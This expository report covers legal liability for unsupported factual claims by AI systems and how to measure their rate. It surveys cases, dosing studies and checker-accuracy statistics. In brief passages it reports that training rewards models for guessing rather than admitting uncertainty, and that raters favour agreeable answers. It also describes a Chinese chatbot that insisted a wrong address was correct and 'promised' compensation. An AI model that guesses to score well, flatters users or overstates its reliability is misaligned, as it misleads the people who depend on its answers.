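# Liability for unsupported factual claims by AI systems in law, medicine and finance

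## What an unsupported claim is and which laws bear on it

Lawyers, clinicians and financial firms now use AI systems built on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a request. These systems sometimes state as fact something that no source supports, which is commonly called a hallucination. When someone acts on a hallucination and is harmed, courts decide who must pay, and regulators and professional bodies decide whether to penalize anyone or require them to change how they work. Most of the law they apply predates the technology.

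### One drug dose and four kinds of error

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six freely available chatbots on three hypothetical patients, run between July and September 2025. One patient was a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, on continuous dialysis, who needed the antibiotic meropenem. In one run Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, correctly calculated how fast the dialysis would clear the drug, but then recommended 320–400 mg a day without showing how it got from the calculation to that dose. The researchers had agreed beforehand, from the literature and their own clinical experience, on 80–120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800–1,200 mg for this child. Claude's dose was at most half that amount. Claude also restated its dose as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct conversion.

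Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, and Hambrick and colleagues expect the same prompts to give different answers in later years. It is still useful to distinguish the kinds of error. The hourly figure is *false*, as anyone can show with a calculator. The daily dose is *unsupported*, because it doesn't follow from anything in the answer, and also false, because the literature points to a much larger dose.

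A claim can also rest on a *bad source*. ChatGPT cited real papers in 14 of its 18 answers, but in four of those the papers did not fit the patient's age. A study of adults, for example, does not support a dose for a toddler.

Now suppose the chatbot had written "1,000 mg a day", which is a good dose, and cited nothing. The claim would have been *true but unsupported*, and a busy doctor would have had no way to tell the good dose from the bad one.

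Something close to this happened when evaluators in Ontario tested AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* describes notes that recorded "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. A real patient might well have no masses, but the next doctor to read the note would think an examination had taken place.

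An **unsupported claim** is a factual statement by an AI system that the sources it had, or ought to have used, do not support. It may still be true. **Grounding** is the link between a statement and a source that supports it. The definition of an unsupported claim includes sources the system ought to have used because the document it retrieves may be out of date. In an example from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the legal research tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by relying on a real case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A computer scientist might call that answer grounded because it follows the retrieved document, but no lawyer would, and the paper classes it as a hallucination.

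**Hallucination** is a looser term than "unsupported claim", and its users disagree on what it covers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes additions that the source does not contain, even accurate ones. Magesh and colleagues count only answers that contain something false or wrongly assert that a source supports them; they call a correct answer with no citation "incomplete". LexisNexis, which sells Lexis+ AI, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues could accept that promise only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. It is therefore worth asking for a definition before relying on the word in a contract or sales brochure.

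The difference between false and unsupported claims also matters in law. A person who sues for compensation normally has to show a loss, and a true statement seldom causes one. A professional body or a supervisor can often act on a failure to check a statement, even if the statement was right.

### Why models produce such claims, and why retrieval does not stop them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, do not. If the birthday appears once or never in the text, the model has little basis for telling it from the 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of wrong statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier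 task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training only partly corrects this, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average. Another cause, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), is that the human raters whose judgments shape a model prefer answers that agree with them.

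*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to saying that unsupported claims are inevitable. It relies on an earlier version of the birthday result and on a separate proof that every language model must fail on some inputs, and it concludes that organisations must govern hallucination rather than wait for it to disappear. That is sensible advice, but the proofs would be a weak defence in court, because neither determines how often a finished product will err on the questions its customers ask. Kalai and colleagues themselves point out that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would be useless, but a company does choose how readily its product answers.

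Professional products usually try to reduce unsupported claims through retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model along with the question. Magesh and colleagues found that legal tools with retrieval, tested in 2024 versions, hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without it, but still often. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by another judge, probably because the search matched the plaintiff's name. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a rule is still in force or applies in the right state. Kalai and colleagues note that when the search finds nothing useful, a model may still guess because its training rewarded guessing over declining to answer.

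Citing good sources does not guarantee that a claim is supported either. In the dosing study, every paper that the search-based chatbot Perplexity cited was real and suited to the patient. Yet its doses scored only 69% for agreement with the literature, compared with 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians.

### How a false sentence travels

In the Ontario tests, 12 of 20 AI scribe systems wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. An error like this involves several parties. The **developer** is the company that builds the model or the product. Often one company trains a general-purpose model (lawyers call it the foundation model developer) and another builds the scribe on top of it (the application developer). The **deployer** is the clinic or hospital that puts the scribe to use. The **professional user** is the doctor, who reads the draft and signs it,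 making it a medical record. The pharmacist who acts on that record has no reason to suspect that software wrote it. The **person harmed** is the patient, who takes the wrong drug and may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Real supply chains can involve more parties. In Ontario, a public purchasing body called Supply Ontario ran the approval process for AI scribes sold to doctors. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), evaluators noticed wrong, invented or missing information in the notes from most of the vendors that won approval. The consultations were simulated, so the results show errors in notes, not injuries to patients. Still, a buyer that has seen such errors will struggle to argue later that they were unexpected.

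Other chains are shorter. A bank customer who asks the bank's chatbot about a fee reads the answer directly, with no professional in between.

An AI system is not a legal person, so claimants have to sue a company or a human being. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, a litigator's account of the American position, observes that these cases depend on human judgment: how people designed, chose, deployed and monitored the system. Claimants in the United States need not know at the outset who was to blame, because they can sue several companies and use the pre-trial exchange of evidence to find out who controlled the risk.

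### The legal routes

The same sentence can engage several bodies of law at once.

| Source of duty | When an unsupported claim engages it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party promised accuracy, care or a checked result and did not deliver it. | Damages, within any limits the contract sets |
| Negligence | Someone who owed another person care built, chose or used the system carelessly, and foreseeable harm followed. | Damages |
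| Negligent misstatement | A business carelessly made a false statement, or adopted one as its own, and someone reasonably relied on it. | Damages, mostly for financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product injured someone or damaged property. The claimant often need not prove carelessness, but countries differ on whether software alone is a product. | Damages |
| Defamation | Someone published a false statement that injured a person's reputation. | Damages, sometimes an order against repeating it |
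| Professional discipline | A licensed person relied on the output without the checks that professional rules demand. | A reprimand, fine, suspension or loss of licence |
| Consumer protection | A business misled consumers, for example about how accurate its product is. | Orders and penalties; in some places damages or refunds too |
| Sector supervision | A bank, hospital or other supervised body failed to control the system it used. | Orders, fines or limits on its business |

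Courts have decided few of these questions for AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a Legal Statement that is the fullest guide for England and Wales. 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* (2026) lists the statement's drafters, most of them practising barristers. The statement does not bind courts, though they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

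Contract is expected to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain, with negligence governing where no contract does. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, explains how this affects each company. The maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads scans, may owe a duty to patients. The maker of a general-purpose model usually will not, because it could hardly foresee every use. The firm places the application developer in the "squeezed middle" because it may have to pay those below it in the chain but be unable to recover anything from its own supplier under the supplier's terms. For a chatbot's false statements, the focus is on the business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority.

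Hambrick and colleagues write that when an AI recommendation contributes to harm, responsibility "remains with the clinician". In England, a National Health Service trust may also be liable, even if it took every reasonable step. Barristers at Deka Chambers explain in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) that a trust cannot defend a patient's claim by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to give. The trust would instead have to seek a contribution from the developer.

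A Chinese court has already ruled on liability for an AI hallucination. Liang recounts in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that a user asked a chatbot app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The app's replies maintained that the address was correct and "promised" ¥100,000 if it was not. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court treated the output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. The United States has no single federal standard for such cases, and Och expects claimants there to plead negligence together with consumer protection and product liability, with results that vary by state.

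### Why law, medicine and finance differ

In legal work, a lawyer usually reads the AI's output first and is personally responsible for checking it. The harm from an unsupported claim tends to be lost money or a weakened case. But a court can penalize the lawyer before anyone has suffered a loss, because the judge or the opposing side may look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented.

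Medicine adds the risk of bodily injury, which courts compensate more readily than any other kind of loss. A clinician may notice a wrong dose that a patient at home would probably miss. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, the Chinese chatbot Doubao advised a two-hour gap between the HIV drug rilpivirine and antacids, although clinical guidelines require four. A patient who followed that advice could weaken the treatment without feeling any different, and no pharmacist would have seen the exchange.

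Unsupported claims in finance almost always cause purely financial loss, and common-law courts are wary of awarding damages for carelessness that does no other harm. They generally look for a contract, or for a relationship in which one side took responsibility for what it told the other. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a fund's annual fee as 0.2% when the prospectus states 1.2%. A customer with £50,000 in the fund pays £500 a year more than expected, which is too little to justify most lawsuits. Across 10,000 such customers the difference is £5 million a year, and a financial regulator can step in without waiting for any of them to sue. If a human adviser repeated the figure, the customer could also complain about the adviser, who has a professional standing to protect and could have checked the prospectus.

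## Measuring how often a system makes unsupported claims

The **unsupported-claim rate** is the share of checked claims, or of checked answers, that lack support. Two testers can examine the same answers from the same system and report 2% and 8% because they made different choices before counting, such as whether to count claims or answers. Anyone who relies on such a figure therefore needs to know how the testers got it.

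### From real questions to labelled claims

The tester first writes down what the system is for and which sources count as support, such as the recording of the consultation for an AI scribe or the current prospectus or fee schedule for a bank's chatbot. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested an automatic checker that compares hospital summaries with the patient's electronic record. Doctors' own summaries contained many more claims unsupported by the record than a model's summaries did, mainly because the doctors had talked to patients and read notes from other wards, and the test record included neither those conversations nor those notes.

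Checking claims against sources the system should have used requires a second look-up. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), a model first checks each claim against the material supplied with the case. If that doesn't settle the claim, the model searches 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. A claim that neither source can settle counts as a fabrication.

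To estimate the rate of unsupported claims in ordinary use, the tester draws real queries at random from the users and period in question. Hard test sets help developers find faults, but the error rates they produce differ from the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. Natural errors can be rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews from an AI conference and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. When errors are that rare, a detector that does well on a test set full of planted errors may raise mostly false alarms.

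The tester then splits each answer into single claims. In an example from Chung and colleagues, "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" claims both that the patient was intubated and that septic shock was the reason. The first claim was right, but the second was wrong because the record gave a procedure as the reason. The method of splitting also changes the denominator of the error rate, since the same hospital summaries yielded 4,182 sentences or 9,108 simple claims. Splitting can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model doing the splitting turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

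A reviewer compares each claim with the sources and marks it supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Contradicted and unmentioned claims both count as unsupported, but recording them separately is useful because an unmentioned claim, like the Ontario scribes' "no masses found", may be true.

Reviewers also grade the severity of each unsupported claim on a scale fixed in advance, so that a misspelt ward name doesn't count as much as a tenfold overdose. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made between seven and eight claims per answer. If the errors had fallen at random, about 29% of answers would have contained at least one, but only 4.8% of answers contained a *major* one. Whoever decides which errors count as major therefore has a lot of control over the headline figure.

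At least two experts should label the claims without seeing each other's labels, and a third should settle disagreements. Single reviewers make many mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators working with long documents were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

The report should state how often the experts agreed, but the plain percentage can flatter them. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 claims and each flags 50 as unsupported, with only 15 flagged by both. They agree on 93% of the claims, nearly all of them easy ones. Of the 85 claims that either reviewer flagged, they agree on 18%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for luck:

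kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement here, so kappa is only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) points out that kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.92 for the same two reviewers. It makes sense to publish the raw counts, including how often the reviewers agreed on claims that at least one of them flagged.

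### One test, two rates

If experts check 400 answers with five claims each and find that 40 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported, the rate is 2% of claims. If those 40 claims appear in 32 different answers, 8% of answers contain at least one. A reader who acts on a whole answer, such as a patient or a bank customer, therefore has an 8% chance of getting one with an unsupported claim. The 2% rate is more useful to an editor estimating how many corrections a batch of drafts will need.

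The error rate per claim and the error rate per answer can also improve by different amounts. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, while its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model made more claims per answer, so each answer had more chances to contain an error.

A sample of 400 leaves some uncertainty, which the tester should express as an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number checked and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

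(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 32 of 400 answers contain unsupported claims, the measured rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 11.1%. A vendor that promised a rate "under 10%" could not rely on this test to prove it, because the interval extends above 10%.

The formula gives too narrow an interval for the 2% because claims in the same answer are not independent. A system that retrieves the wrong document may get three claims wrong at once. If eight of the 32 answers contained two errors each and the rest contained one, the interval should be about 15% wider than the formula gives for 2,000 separate claims. A common remedy is to resample whole answers many times and measure how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same method to reviews of scientific papers, resampling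 82 papers 10,000 times and keeping each paper's comparisons together.

When a system declines some questions, its error rate also depends on whether those questions are counted in the denominator. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and answered 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and answered 75% wrongly. Over all questions, the newer model made about a third as many errors. But when it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, against 76% for o4-mini. The second comparison is the relevant one for a user who has received an answer, and testers should report the refusal rate with either one.

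Relative improvements don't show how often a system makes unsupported claims. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports a company figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. That could be a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%.

### When a test finds no errors

A system can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, a result known as the **rule of three**. It therefore takes about 300 error-free answers to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for below 0.1%. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000 for its clinical summaries.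 Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 trials without a severe hallucination.

The rule of three assumes that the reviewers would have noticed an error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a commercial assistant that takes food and drink orders. The assistant's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, which by the rule would put the failure rate below about 3%. But people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule should instead be applied to the gate, which caught none of the 23 known defects and so probably catches fewer than 13% of defects of that kind.

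### What an imperfect checker does to the rate

Chung and colleagues needed 1,618 hours of clinicians' work to label the claims about 100 patients. Because expert time is expensive, many testers give the job to a second language model, often called a judge. Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. **Sensitivity** is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and **specificity** is the share of supported claims that it does not flag.

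Suppose a checker with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity reads the same 2,000 claims. It flags 32 of the 40 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of the 1,960 supported ones, or about 39. More than half of the roughly 71 flags are therefore false alarms, and the raw rate is 3.6% when the true rate is 2%. Even a good checker overstates a low rate, because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones.

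Anyone who knows the two accuracy figures can undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which goes back to the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The observed rate is the sum of the true catches and the false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

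true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78, or 2%. The denominator is worth checking before anyone uses the formula, because the correction becomes unstable when it is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For Zhang's gate, which flagged nothing, the formula reduces to zero divided by zero.

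In practice the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a batch of claims that both experts and the checker have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, and writing *p* for the observed rate, *r* for the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the calibration set, the standard error is:

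√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims in the calibration set, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so adding supported claims reduces it most. Raising the number of supported claims to 1,000 narrows the margin to 1.5 points.

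But if experts labelled 1,100 claims drawn at random, without a checker, the margin would be about 0.8 points. (All three margins treat claims as independent.) Lee and colleagues also find, more generally, that the corrected checker has its greatest advantage when about half the answers are wrong and loses that advantage when errors are rare. For a mature product with a low error rate, a random sample read by experts may be simpler and more precise. A checker is still useful for screening large volumes for claims that a person should look at.

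### How well checkers agree with experts

The VeriFact study is the most detailed test in medicine. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each of 13,290 statements, and other physicians settled the cases where all three differed. On simple claims from model-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. On claims that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported", they agreed only 34% of the time. Part of that drop comes from the selection, which removes every claim that all three judged supported. But AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.09 on the remaining claims, so the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance would predict on the claims that matter most.

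VeriFact's best setup matched the final labels on 88.8% of simple claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the checker outperforms the average clinician, but the evidence is weaker than that because the checker was scored against a pooled and corrected verdict, while each clinician was scored against another who could also be wrong. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many of the rare unsupported claims the checker caught.

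Other studies report similar agreement between AI judges and people. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and a small OpenAI model labelled the same 200 claims, and the model's labels matched each student's slightly more often than the students' labels matched each other. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* reports the same pattern for 150 medical claims that two of its authors labelled blind. This level of agreement is a modest achievement where human reviewers often disagree.

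The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels marking which of 900 answers to general-knowledge questions were false, and compared them with the verdicts of seven model judges. When the instructions told GPT-5.4 to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support, it flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from one model. When the instructions asked about falsehood instead, its verdicts agreed much more closely with the human labels. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar verdicts under both sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 was arguably following the first instructions, because many true details were missing from the reference answer. A tester who wants to measure support should therefore give the judge the full source and tell it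 to check for support rather than truth.

| Study | What people labelled | People with each other | Checker with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Simple claims in model-written hospital summaries | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Valjakka and colleagues | 900 general-knowledge answers, 300 of them labelled twice | kappa 0.81 | GPT-5.4: kappa 0.02–0.31 when asked about support, 0.62–0.78 when asked about falsehood |
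| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | 200 claims from a public test set | 73% | 76.5% and 77% |
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | Scientific claims | 72%, kappa 0.30 | 69%, kappa 0.27 |

The last row probably flatters the checker, because the annotators worked mainly from web snippets that the checker itself had found.

Agreement figures like these cannot go straight into the correction formula, which needs sensitivity and specificity. Valjakka and colleagues publish error counts from which both can be calculated. Under the better instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 88% of the false answers (sensitivity) and correctly passed 85% of the good ones (specificity). A checker with those rates would report a rate of about 17% for a system whose true rate was 2%. On an easier task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point,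 *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found a specificity of 96.8% for the same model. The 98% in the worked example is therefore somewhat generous, and a tester has to measure specificity on the documents the system will handle.

Sometimes an automated checker records a problem but this triggers no response. In 125 of 220 conversations with the ordering assistant, Zhang and colleagues found that the model judge had noted a suspected bug. None of the notes reached the quality gate, which the company had set to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge's score sheet had no category for orders placed without confirmation, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice".

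### Omissions and citations that do not support the claim

Checking claims one by one covers only what the system wrote, so a discharge summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can get a perfect score. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact cannot detect omissions. The model-written summaries in their study had a median length of 164 words, against 334 for the doctors' versions, and the support scores do not measure whether the shorter summaries left out anything important. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts the omission of crucial details as a kind of hallucination, but most claim checkers do not.

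To measure omissions, experts read the source before seeing the answer and list the facts that a safe answer must include. They then count how many are missing. If 50 summaries should contain eight such facts each and 12 of the 400 are absent, the omission rate is 3%. Testers should report this rate alongside the unsupported-claim rate, because a developer can lower the latter just by making the system write less.

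Citations need their own checks. A program can confirm that a cited document exists, but it would have passed *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that Lexis+ AI attributed to a judge who does not exist. Someone still has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the sentence, is current, and applies to the patient, product or jurisdiction in question. If an evaluator checks 200 citations and finds that every document is real but 30 do not support the sentence they are attached to, the rate of invented citations is zero and the rate of unsupportive ones is 15%. A vendor that published only the first figure would mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate. Claims with no citation need a separate count, because otherwise a system could improve its score by citing less.

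### After a model update

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Deployers often rent a model that its developer can replace, and the new version is not always better. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations found major errors in 7.3% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. A hospital that tested GPT-5 Thinking but then received GPT-5.1 Thinking would have been relying on a figure that was too low. The system can also change while the model stays the same, for example when someone edits its instructions or adds to the documents it searches.

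Old and new published figures are often not comparable. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra card that its scores generally can't be compared with those in earlier cards, because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. It is safer to run the same queries through both versions and have the same reviewers judge the results. OpenAI did something like this before releasing GPT-5.5, though mainly to look for unsafe content. It took recent conversations with the previous model and had the new one rewrite the last reply. With two separate samples of 400 answers, a rise from 8% to 12% would be about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. Using the same queries for both versions usually makes a real change easier to detect.

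The checker also needs recalibrating for a new model, because it may make different kinds of mistake on that model's writing. In counts from Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 acted as the checker with the same instructions and correctly passed 91% of the good answers from Google's Gemma model but only 73% of those from Mistral's. People judged that 51% of the Mistral answers contained an error, while GPT-5.4 flagged 59%. Correcting that 59% with the accuracy figures from Gemma would give 65%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected number.

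## Deciding whether harm was foreseeable and who owed a duty of care

People who sue in negligence over an AI system's false statement must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused their loss, and that loss of that kind was foreseeable. The system's error rate is evidence on several of these points but does not settle any of them. For example, a hospital whose system errs in 0.1% of its answers can be more careless in using it than a hospital whose system errs in 2%.

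*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, works through these steps for AI. It is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 and does not bind courts. Matthew Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters described the current law and deliberately gave no opinion on what it should be. The statement covers only unintended harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the subjects the statement leaves out, including data protection and public authorities' use of AI.

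### Who owes a duty

A professional who uses AI owes the same duty of care as before. A radiologist, for example, owes it to the patient whether or not software helps to read the scan. Employers are also responsible for employees who use AI carelessly, under the rule of vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong. But the drafters conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because software is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) points out that the final statement qualifies this. An organisation cannot pass certain duties to a supplier, including the one that makes an NHS trust liable for a faulty diagnostic tool and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

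The maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads scans, may owe patients a duty under a test that A&O Shearman sets out. The test requires that the maker knew, or ought to have known, that the output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect and that they would cause harm. Difficulty of detection matters most for language models, because their false statements usually read as smoothly as their true ones. For example, an AI scribe's invented "no masses found" is much harder for a doctor to spot than a drug name garbled into nonsense, which a pharmacist would query.

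Developers of general-purpose AI are unlikely to owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but may owe one where both the use and the harm were foreseeable, according to Deka Chambers. The claimants in *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case about a suicide, argue that OpenAI should have built in protections for vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised Raine more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. *Winters v. OpenAI*, a suit over medical advice, may raise the question of duty again. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer's exposure to liability also grows with how much a system can do without human input.

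The drafters concluded, to some lawyers' surprise, that an application developer that has sent out updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to owe a duty than one that never did. They rely on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who fixed bugs in cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. A&O Shearman doubts that developers would therefore be safer leaving errors alone, because an unfixed error makes injury more likely and leaving it in place could itself be a breach.

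### Which harms are foreseeable

The kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the exact accident need not have been. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion, which badly burned one of them. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have predicted the explosion but awarded damages because burns are a predictable result of children playing with paraffin lamps.

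Harm from a dosing tool is foreseeable if a reasonable maker would have expected some wrong doses and known that wrong doses injure patients. The maker need not have foreseen that the tool would recommend 320 mg of meropenem a day for a particular two-year-old. A defendant therefore gains little by arguing that nobody can predict an individual hallucination. The drafters accept that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure hard to predict. That might help a defendant whose system failed in an unfamiliar way, but invented facts are probably the best-known weakness of language models.

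Published error rates make it even harder to deny that errors were foreseeable. OpenAI published a major-error rate of 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so neither it nor a hospital that had read the figure could claim to be surprised by a wrong answer. But an average over all kinds of conversation is weak evidence about any particular use. A children's ward can't learn from it how often the model will get an infant's dose wrong, so a careful ward would test that itself.

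Harm can be foreseeable even when a system's error rate is low, although a low rate may help to show that the defendant took enough care. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could foresee such an injury, but held that the chance was small enough for a reasonable club to ignore. AI companies can seldom use that argument because their systems answer so many questions. A system that gives a million answers a month with an error rate of 0.1% gets 1,000 of them wrong.

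A developer's warning that its model can make mistakes is evidence that the developer foresaw them. Giving the warning may also count as part of taking reasonable care, and a later section covers how far such disclaimers protect a company. The warning also puts users on notice, so a law firm that has seen it cannot easily say that it expected every citation to be real.

Marketing can weaken a developer's defence. The best argument for the developer of a general-purpose model is that it could not foresee the use that led to the harm. If it advertises the model to hospitals or publishes the model's scores on medical tests, that argument becomes much weaker for medical uses. Claims about accuracy also make it foreseeable that users will check less. A lawyer who buys a tool with "hallucination-free" citations may reasonably think the subscription covers checking them, even though professional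 rules still require the lawyer to check. Courts have not yet decided how much weight to give such advertising in a negligence claim about a language model, but it is relevant to the ordinary test of what a reasonable company would have expected.

### False statements that cost only money

The leading English case on purely financial loss is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank replied that it could meet its ordinary business commitments. The client collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

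Many American states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often adopt. It applies to someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The claimant must have been justified in relying on the information and must have lost money in the transaction the supplier meant to influence, or one much like it. The claimant must also belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew that its customer meant to guide.

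These limits matter for AI because anyone can copy an answer. Suppose a data company sells an investment fund an AI tool for valuing bonds, and the tool invents a credit rating. The fund has a plausible claim under section 552, but a stranger who saw a screenshot of the answer online and bought the same bond does not. The developer of the underlying model is also hard to hold liable, because it probably knew nothing of either purchase. A consumer choosing a savings account may also have difficulty, because the section refers to *business* transactions, and may do better under consumer protection law.

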